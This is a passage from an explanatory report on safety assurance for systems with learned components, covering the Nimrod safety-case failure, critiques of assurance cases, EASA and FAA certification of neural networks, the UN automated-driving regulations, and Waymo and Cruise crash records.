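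The case's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports. Independent review is the usual answer to doubts about assurance cases, but here it was nominal and achieved nothing. The people who knew the aircraft best had no part in the work either. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that few staff at the Nimrod's home base even knew the case existed. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the Review's findings in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

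Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If a flaw destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 40 years on average, the fleet would still have a 47 percent chance of flying for 30 years without such a loss. A clean record would be only about twice as likely with a sound design. BAE's predecessor had also fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and much of the record predated that change.

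He recommended that the ministry bring the work in-house, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename the documents "risk cases" to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to his statement of December 2009, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

Haddon-Cave pointed out that an earlier public inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard much the same complaints about railway safety cases, which suggests that the Nimrod was more than a case of plain negligence. The complaints were that consultants wrote safety cases to satisfy the rules, and auditors checked the paperwork without asking whether the case itself was any good.

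### Does an assurance case invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment on independent programs in Section 3, thinks the method is at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she argued against making safety cases a basis of regulation in the United States. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 thread on a safety engineers' mailing list. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, and she believes this confirmation bias affects reviewers as well as authors. She also doubts that regulators can find enough experts to judge a new argument for every system.

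Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past experience. She argues that when a rule requires a company to follow a certain process, the company can't choose which evidence to submit. Peter Ladkin, whose work on statistical testing appears in Section 4, replied in the same thread by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias.

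Ladkin's question is a good one, because rules leave room for judgement too. Boeing went through an established safety assessment for the 737 MAX and still assumed that pilots would react as it hoped. Leveson's alternative is also harder to apply to learned components, because good rules need a history of successes and failures, and hardly any exists yet. Paterson and colleagues give this lack of established practice as a reason for using safety cases.

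Her diagnosis is harder to rebut than her remedy. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Her point about expertise also fits SMIRK, whose developers needed considerable time to agree on what counted as a false detection.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety cases and found fallacies in all of them, such as leaving out important evidence or drawing a conclusion that the evidence did not support. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, but a regulator has no reason to rely on a conclusion that the argument doesn't support.

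A diagram doesn't prevent such mistakes. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN drawings several yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". He also worries that authors who begin with the goal "the system is safe" will shape their reasoning to fit it.

### Searching for reasons to doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing and judging cases, partly to counter this bias. Authors must record defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false or an argument might fail. They must then refute each defeater, change the system or the case, or openly accept the remaining doubt. The refutations stay in the case so that reviewers can start from what the authors considered.

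Applied to SMIRK, the method might start with the claim that the component identifies pedestrians whatever their appearance. An obvious defeater is that the monitor might reject people whose clothes differ from those in its training pictures. To refute it, the team would have to compare misses with and without the monitor for each person, and the construction worker's 2,600 misses would stand out. They could then retrain the monitor with more kinds of clothing and test it on another new pedestrian figure.

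Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good model passes a test 99 percent of the time and a bad one passes 90 percent of the time. A pass is then almost no evidence that the model is good, since a good model is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a bad one. If a bad model passes just 5 percent of the time, a good one is about 20 times as likely to pass. Teams therefore have a reason to run tests that a bad model would probably fail, such as the trials that started near the obstacle.

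The arguments in an assurance case must be as close to logical proof as possible. The broader claim must follow if the narrower claims are all true, and any extra condition this requires must be written down as its own claim. For example, "We have dealt with every hazard that we identified" doesn't imply "the system is safe" unless the case also shows that all the important hazards were identified. In the Nimrod case, not even all the identified hazards had been dealt with.

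Raising and refuting defeaters, or specific doubts about the argument, guards well against careless reasoning but only partly against bias. Authors can still choose weak defeaters that are easy to refute, so someone who gains nothing from approval should write some of them. No one can list every way a network might fail, and a long list of refuted doubts might even make reviewers overconfident, as a long GSN diagram can.

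### Putting a number on confidence

A reader will want to know how confident to be in the top claim. Some researchers attach a probability to each claim in the tree and use these to calculate confidence in the top one. Suppose the top claim needs all six AMLAS stages to be sound, and an assessor is 95 percent sure of each.

| Assumption about the doubts | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|
| All six come from the same possible mistake | 95% |
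| They are independent | 74% |
| No two of the six claims can be false together | 70% |

The assessor rarely knows which row applies. Poor data could undermine both the training and the verification, while a wrong requirement could be a separate problem. The answer also depends on the structure of the tree. If each claim is split in two and the assessor is 95 percent sure of every half, the figure that assumes independence falls to 54 percent, although the system has not changed.

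Averaging is worse, because having no confidence that a fatal hazard like H73 is controlled would hardly affect the score. If a case covers 100 hazards and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the engineers have controlled each of 99 but has no confidence about the last, the average is still 98 percent.

However, numbers can show how demanding a claim is. An assessor might be 95 percent sure that a braking system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, the system always fails if the assessor is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 5 percent. By this reasoning, which follows the conservative method in Section 4, guaranteeing a failure chance of at most one in 10,000 would require the assessor's doubt to be below one in 10,000.

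*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. Their inventors usually offer an example in which the answer looks plausible, rather than an experiment or a comparison with past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby allow probabilities, but only alongside a check of the logic, a search for defeaters and a judgement of the remaining risks. That approach seems right. A measured failure rate belongs in the case, and rough probabilities can help a team decide which doubt to work on next, but a regulator should not approve a system because its case received a confidence score of 95 percent.

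### Do assurance cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases are effective. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) treat their effectiveness as an open question and accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism. This concession is notable because Habli and Hawkins helped create AMLAS and so have strong reason to believe in the method.

Comparisons between industries don't settle whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson argued that accident rates are higher in industries that use safety cases, a claim that the *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes. Offshore oil, railways and aviation differ in many other ways, and governments may demand safety cases where accidents have been worst. Wilkinson adds that regulators often combine detailed rules with broader goals, which makes it hard to classify industries for the comparison.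 Still, danger alone is a poor excuse for a high accident rate, since airliners and nuclear submarines have very few accidents, as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* points out. It also warns of a "paperwork culture" in which staff spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe.

The Nimrod's safety case gave false reassurance, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Sujan and colleagues (2016), who reviewed practice in six British industries, suggest that hospitals should use them to set out risks rather than to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. An author who has to expose risks has less reason to hide the construction worker's row in a table.

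Accidents are too rare for a quick trial of whether safety cases prevent them, but researchers can test the intermediate steps. Habli and colleagues propose working out what safety cases are supposed to achieve, and how, and then choosing studies to match. In one such study, researchers could plant known errors in finished cases, much as engineers inject faults into hardware, and count how many the reviewers find. The SMIRK case was an unplanned first test of this kind, and it still contains the two different limits for missed pedestrians after independent verification and a journal's peer review.

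## What do regulators accept for learned components?

As of December 2026, aviation regulators accept learned components only where a failure would do limited harm, and they still agree with each applicant separately on what evidence is needed. Road regulators went further in June 2026, when they adopted rules that let a self-driving car win approval largely on its maker's assurance case, even if neural networks do most of the driving.

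### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's answer to the gaps described in Section 5 is learning assurance, which developers carry out along the W-shaped path from Section 6. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the objectives that developers have to meet along the way. For the traffic detector, the work would run roughly like this:

1. Engineers use the aircraft's safety analysis to set the network's requirements, operational design domain and assurance level.
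2. They write requirements for the data, such as how complete the pictures must be and how accurate the labels, and check the data against them.
3. They train the network and record the data, tools and settings, so that an auditor can trace how they produced that exact version.
4. They test the network on independent data, put a limit on how much worse it could do on new pictures, and measure the effect of disturbances.
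5. They convert the network for the aircraft's computer, document every change and show that none makes it worse.
6. They install it in the system and carry on up the right side of the ordinary V.

Bounding performance on new images is probably the hardest of these tasks. EASA wants a numerical bound, which developers can support with a mix of tests and theory. But theoretical guarantees are still very weak (Section 6), so most of the support has to come from tests, and it can't be better than the test data.

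EASA also expects developers to explain the network's outputs to two groups. Engineers and auditors need enough detail to trace a fault, perhaps from a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the output. Pilots need something they can use in seconds, such as a box around the approaching aircraft. Where developers can't fully explain a network, EASA expects extra safeguards. The system must also record data that investigators can use after an accident.

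EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested they ask applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. Boeing's engineers made unrealistic assumptions about how pilots would respond when MCAS malfunctioned.

### No networks at levels A and B for now

EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or below, and only if developers trained them offline on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the limit to a lack of operating experience and of accepted assurance methods. Developers can't avoid the limit by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

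The arithmetic in Section 4 gives another reason to draw the line there. The table shows how long 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need to demonstrate the tolerated rate for each class of failure with 95 percent confidence.

| Level | Worst failure | Tolerated rate per hour | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
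| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A determined developer could back up the assurance work with a direct measurement at level C, but nobody could at level B, so a regulator there would have to rely almost entirely on new and largely untried methods.

The limit could affect even a modest product. Silent loss of the traffic detector can be hazardous (see Section 1), and a hazardous failure normally requires level B. Ordinary software can warn the crew when the detector stops, but it would not detect that a working network had missed an aircraft, and the monitors designed to predict such misses (see Section 3) are too unreliable to depend on.

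### Proposed rules and a draft beyond them

EASA published its first proposed AI regulation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It would set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA wrote it to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation.

The proposal classifies systems by "AI level", which describes how much a person still does. This is separate from the assurance level, which depends on how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 system assists people, as the traffic detector does when it marks aircraft on a display. A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. A Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention. The November proposal covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

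Comments closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet answered them and that a second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA handles early applications with special conditions, which are extra requirements it writes for a novel design.

EASA's technical guidance is ahead of its rulemaking. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. Section 1 classed a false detection as catastrophic when a pilotless aircraft acts on it near the ground, which would put that function at level A. If EASA keeps its initial limit, it will have guidance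 for some uses that it is not yet willing to approve.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the Act applies to aviation through changes to aviation law, the delay should give EASA more time to finish its rules.

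### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The FAA began later than EASA, in about 2022, and chose to learn from real applications before writing general rules. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants use the existing approval process wherever it works, starting with functions where a mistake would do little harm. Where that process doesn't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on a solution in an "issue paper", a formal document about one novel design.

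Collins Aerospace provided an early test case with its Recommended Cruise Level function, the small network from Section 5 that advises pilots on altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins chose a level D function so that its engineers and the FAA could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It explained where the training data came from, how engineers had selected them, and which tools and settings they had used in training. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

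The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not relax any requirement because the network was only a small piece of the software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms if applicants supply enough evidence. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. Their account gives no accuracy figures or pass marks, so readers can't judge how demanding the evidence was. The case was also about as easy as such a case can be, because engineers could check the network against the algorithm it replaced and level D does not require checks on detailed requirements. The agreement is a useful precedent for other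 small networks that imitate a known function, but much less useful for a network that looks for gliders in camera images.

### What the FAA wants to measure

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for them and show that the finished system meets those requirements. The last column gives illustrative examples, not Collins's actual requirements.

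| Characteristic | Meaning | For a cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | How often the network picks the same altitude as the old algorithm |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | What it recommends for an aircraft heavier than any in the data |
| Expected error | The error to expect in use | How far its altitude is from the best one on an average flight |
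| Confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | How sure engineers are that the average error stays below a limit |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Whether one extra knot of wind moves the answer by 2,000 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether they include short flights, light loads and strong headwinds |

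This list explains the FAA's main worry about the draft industry standard for learned components (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the United States). The FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on evaluating the finished model. The National Research Council made much the same complaint about conventional software (see Section 1).

The committee's description of the draft partly answers the FAA. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with performance against set thresholds. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. A detector will always miss some aircraft, so "correct" can only mean that it misses no more than its requirements allow, and someone has to measure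 that on the finished product. The FAA is right to insist on that measurement, but it also needs records of how developers chose the data, because a good score on badly chosen pictures would mean little.

### A late standard and an unfinished certification

A joint standard would save companies from having to prove the same thing in two different ways. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) for conventional software, and industry hopes they will treat ED-324 the same way. EASA wants ED-324 soon because its own rulemaking depends on it.

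The draft has moved slowly. The first ballot at SAE International, the American standards body, ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the European committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new publication target of 31 December. EUROCAE expects the worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

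The standard's first issue will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled data, and only up to level C, so developers can't use it if the safety analysis calls for level A or B. The committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for those levels, so EASA's refusal and the gap in the standard reinforce each other. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately.

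PilotEye, a traffic detector from Daedalean and Avidyne, had not been certified as of October 2025, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, published that month by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA and EASA were assessing it at the same time and following each other's progress. It had passed two of four audits, and the third had been due to start that summer. The FAA's four audits usually cover planning, development, verification and final review, so PilotEye still had to pass the audit of its test evidence. Destinus, a Dutch maker of uncrewed aircraft, had agreed to buy Daedalean and planned to use its technology in uncrewed flight systems.

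Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first learned systems by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work lists proposals, guidance and research but no approved product, and describes AI assistance for aircrew as still exploratory.

### Two UN instruments for automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain, from a car that drives itself only on motorways to a taxi with no driver. Systems that assist a driver, such as adaptive cruise control, come under other rules.

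The Forum put the same technical requirements into two legal instruments because its members belong to two treaties. This has caused some confusion about when the rules take effect.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, including the EU, Japan and South Korea | 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada |
| Vote on 24 June 2026 | Unanimous | 12 in favour, 3 abstentions |
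| Status in December 2026 | In a six-month objection period | In the treaty's register since 24 June |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which accept one another's approvals | None until a country puts it into its own law |

A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July started the objection period for the first instrument. The regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. Nobody voted against it. The other instrument became official on the day of the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page of the Forum's session reports. It has no date on which it becomes binding. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*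 reported in June that the framework would enter into force in roughly a month, which doesn't match the timing of either instrument.

The United States is free to adopt all, part or none of the second instrument. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a country that voted for such a regulation should start the process of adopting it, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. On 31 July, NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management and safety cases. China is preparing a national regulation that starts from the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

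### What a manufacturer has to show

The Forum's members were told in March that the rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports. A manufacturer has five main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Auditors check it.
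- It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads.
- It must show that its simulators and other test environments are credible.
- It must write a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, for the automated driving feature.
- It must monitor the cars in service and report serious events quickly and general trends periodically. Each car must store safety-relevant data.

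The rules on simulators address the problems in Section 6. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. Under such a rule, the developers of Daedalean's landing aid would have had to declare that the simulated errors did not persist as the network's real errors did, and an assessor could then have asked for more flights.

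Under the same amendment, manufacturers must also describe in the safety case how the system responds to failures, for instance with redundant parts, dissimilar backups, a fallback mode or the removal of some automated functions. These are the techniques from Section 3, and an assessor should ask the same questions about shared causes of failure.

Authorities can order track tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. These tests can expose a system that fails often or doesn't behave as described. They can't establish a low failure rate, because nobody can run enough of them (see Section 4).

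None of these rules are specific to learned components, because the Forum meant them to be technology-neutral. For advice on the network itself, carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to AI and covers data, training, testing and the assurance argument. A separate UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before sending it to customers' cars. The document also prohibits cars from learning on the road.

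### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and free of unreasonable risk. The rules do not define this driver in numbers. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they arrived at their benchmark. They can compare the system with a reference driver or judge its behaviour directly, and neither approach is presumed to be better.

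That freedom can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and that the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared whoever is driving. Braking alone takes 15 metres, so whether the car stops in time depends on the reaction time.

| Who is driving | Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
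| Quick reference driver | 0.5 seconds | 22.5 metres | Stops in time |
| Automated system | 0.8 seconds | 27 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h |
| Slower reference driver | 1 second | 30 metres | Hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h |

The system performs better than one reference driver and worse than the other, and a manufacturer could describe either driver as competent and careful. An assessor would have to ask where the reaction time came from and whether the manufacturer chose it before or after seeing the results.

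Even the list of road users is unsettled. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures asked the drafting experts to count animals as "other road users". The experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Objections from carmakers and safety advocates

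NHTSA invited comments on the draft in January 2026, and carmakers and consumer advocates both criticized the benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most new cars sold in the United States, supported the global regulation overall but objected that nobody can yet measure a competent and careful driver. Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the comparison as a general idea but called it insufficient without objective criteria. Both objections are right, but neither group proposed a pass mark. A limit on deaths would be objective, but testing a car against it before approval would take far too many miles (Section 4). The scenario-based measures that the Alliance prefers are more practical, but they cover only the scenarios that someone has thought of.

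The Alliance also objected to the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It pointed out that sensors get blocked, other people act unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. The word "cause" already excludes many such crashes, but the Alliance has a good legal point that US safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to test its own cars against them.

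The Alliance's complaint about simulation is weaker. It considered the draft far too prescriptive, even specifying the qualifications of individual staff, but also complained that the draft set no threshold for sufficient validation. Staff qualifications are a poor guide to whether a simulator is accurate, but the evidence in Section 6 is a strong reason to require manufacturers to check their simulators against reality and document the limits.

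The sharpest disagreement is over who should check the safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA mostly steps in after the cars are on the road. The Alliance wants to keep that system. It argues that regulating a company's procedures does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers bring subjective judgement. Consumer Reports wants independent assessment, warning that safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations".

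The Nimrod case partly supports both warnings. Outside review failed, but so did the judgement of the people who wrote the safety case, which self-certification would leave unchallenged. A US system without independent review would at least need to make safety cases public, so that outsiders could find mistakes like those in the SMIRK case.

The two groups also want different reporting on cars in service. The Alliance fears that a threshold of "medical attention" could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor knock to a sensor could count as serious because the car needs a tow. Consumer Reports wants more detail, including whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether a remote operator was helping, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Mileage matters most, because a crash count that would be alarming over a million miles, such as ten, would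 be unremarkable over a hundred million.

### How the two sectors compare

| | Aviation | Road vehicles under the UN rules |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators examine | The learned component and the system around it | The whole automated driving system |
| Main evidence | Data checks, training records, tests on independent data, ordinary safety analysis | Management audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests, service reports |
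| Pass mark | Tolerated failure rates for the system, and performance limits that each applicant agrees with the regulator | As safe as a competent and careful driver, with no unreasonable risk |
| Limit on the network's role | Level C or below at first | No comparable ceiling |
| Who checks | EASA or the FAA, before approval | A government approval authority under the 1958 Agreement; each country decides under the 1998 Agreement |
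| Mainly left to judgement | Whether the data are good enough | Whether the safety case is convincing and the benchmark fair |

EASA and the UN rules differ more than they seem to in the role they permit a network. Aviation classes an accident that kills one pedestrian as hazardous and tolerates a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is of the same order, at 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for their assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour. A network that has to find pedestrians for a driverless car therefore has roughly the job of a level B component. EASA will not yet accept a network in such a role, while the UN rules allow one if the manufacturer's case is good enough.

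Regulators have reasons to treat cars and aircraft differently. A car can usually stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying. A self-driving car also replaces human drivers, who cause many deaths, whereas a network in an airliner would join a system that is already very safe. These are reasons to accept more uncertainty about the car, but they do not make the evidence about its network any stronger.

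The road rules also depend heavily on the people who read the safety case. Under the 1958 Agreement, approval in one country is valid in all the others that apply the regulation, so a manufacturer might take a weak case to whichever authority is least able to find its faults. The regulation sets competence requirements for approval authorities. When Switzerland asked in January whether these also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad, the British representative said they apply only to the authority that grants it.

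The drafters have more work to do on learned components. Their next meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, has "end-to-end systems" on its agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In such a system, one large network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, so assessors have no separate pedestrian detector to test. The group expects to propose at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

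## How have systems with learned components performed in service?

Driverless taxis have the fullest service record of any safety-critical system that relies heavily on learned components. Aviation has no comparable record because regulators have approved few neural networks. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

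### Waymo's crashes against those of human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
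| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the standard formula for rare events and treat the human rate as exact. They account for chance but not for bias in the benchmark.

Waymo's staff did this analysis, using methods they have published in peer-reviewed journals. They built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also counted the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

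Roughly 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. The other two human rates are not corrected, so those comparisons probably slightly understate Waymo's reductions.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent. This is good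 independent evidence, although Waymo supplied the mileage figures.

In some cities, the choice of human benchmark greatly affects the comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the busy districts where its taxis operate, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo has fewer injury crashes by either benchmark, 90 percent fewer in its own analysis and 76 percent fewer in theirs.

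### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

A driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside, so fewer people can get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this effect in federal crash reports from all driverless operators. Among crashes above a set severity, someone was injured in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap.

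That is a reason to be careful with injury figures, but it doesn't account for Waymo's record, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, usually with its car in front. In Jang's data, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking could cause some of these crashes. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers' cars, but the uncertainty interval just includes the possibility of no difference.

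### What the mileage can't show

Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock required in Section 4, but their figure assumed no deaths. Federal reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

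In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars could have been in at most one for the data to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is lower. Waymo rightly doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small.

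The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as the "competent and careful" human in the UN rules. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers overall. They had 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent car models, a somewhat stricter comparison.

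The totals combine many versions of the software. They are strong evidence that Waymo's development process has so far produced good versions, but weak evidence about any single update. They also exclude freeways, where several of Waymo's problems in 2026 occurred.

None of these findings apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues note that other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them.

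### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her too. The taxi stopped, then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to move out of traffic instead of staying still. The woman's legs were still in view of one of the car's cameras, but the software did not classify or track them.

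Testers could easily have overlooked this scenario, because few people would think to stage a pedestrian being thrown from one car to another. Engineers could have guarded against it without foreseeing it, by requiring the car to stay still after any collision with a possible pedestrian until it had established that nobody was underneath. Pulling over is usually safe, but the designers had treated it as safe in a case where, in the terms of Section 3, the fallback itself was the hazard.

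Cruise then made things worse by not mentioning the dragging in several meetings with regulators. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging or the attempt to pull over before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. Staff played a video of the crash at these meetings, but a poor internet connection sometimes kept officials from seeing the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

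California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a federal penalty of $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

Teoh and colleagues mention one other crash that ended a programme, in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The NTSB found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Here too a requirement was missing, and the safety driver who should have made up for it was looking at a phone.

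### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has had no comparable disaster, but it has repeatedly had to correct how its cars behave. Its US recalls are mostly software updates, since it owns the whole fleet.

| Problem | What happened | What Waymo did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Schools in Austin listed 19 illegal passes by November 2025 | Updated the software that month and filed a recall in December | At least five passes after the update, and a new federal query in November 2026 |
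| Flooded roads | Two empty cars entered floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, and a creek swept one away | Tightened weather limits and recalled 3,791 cars | More safeguards in development |
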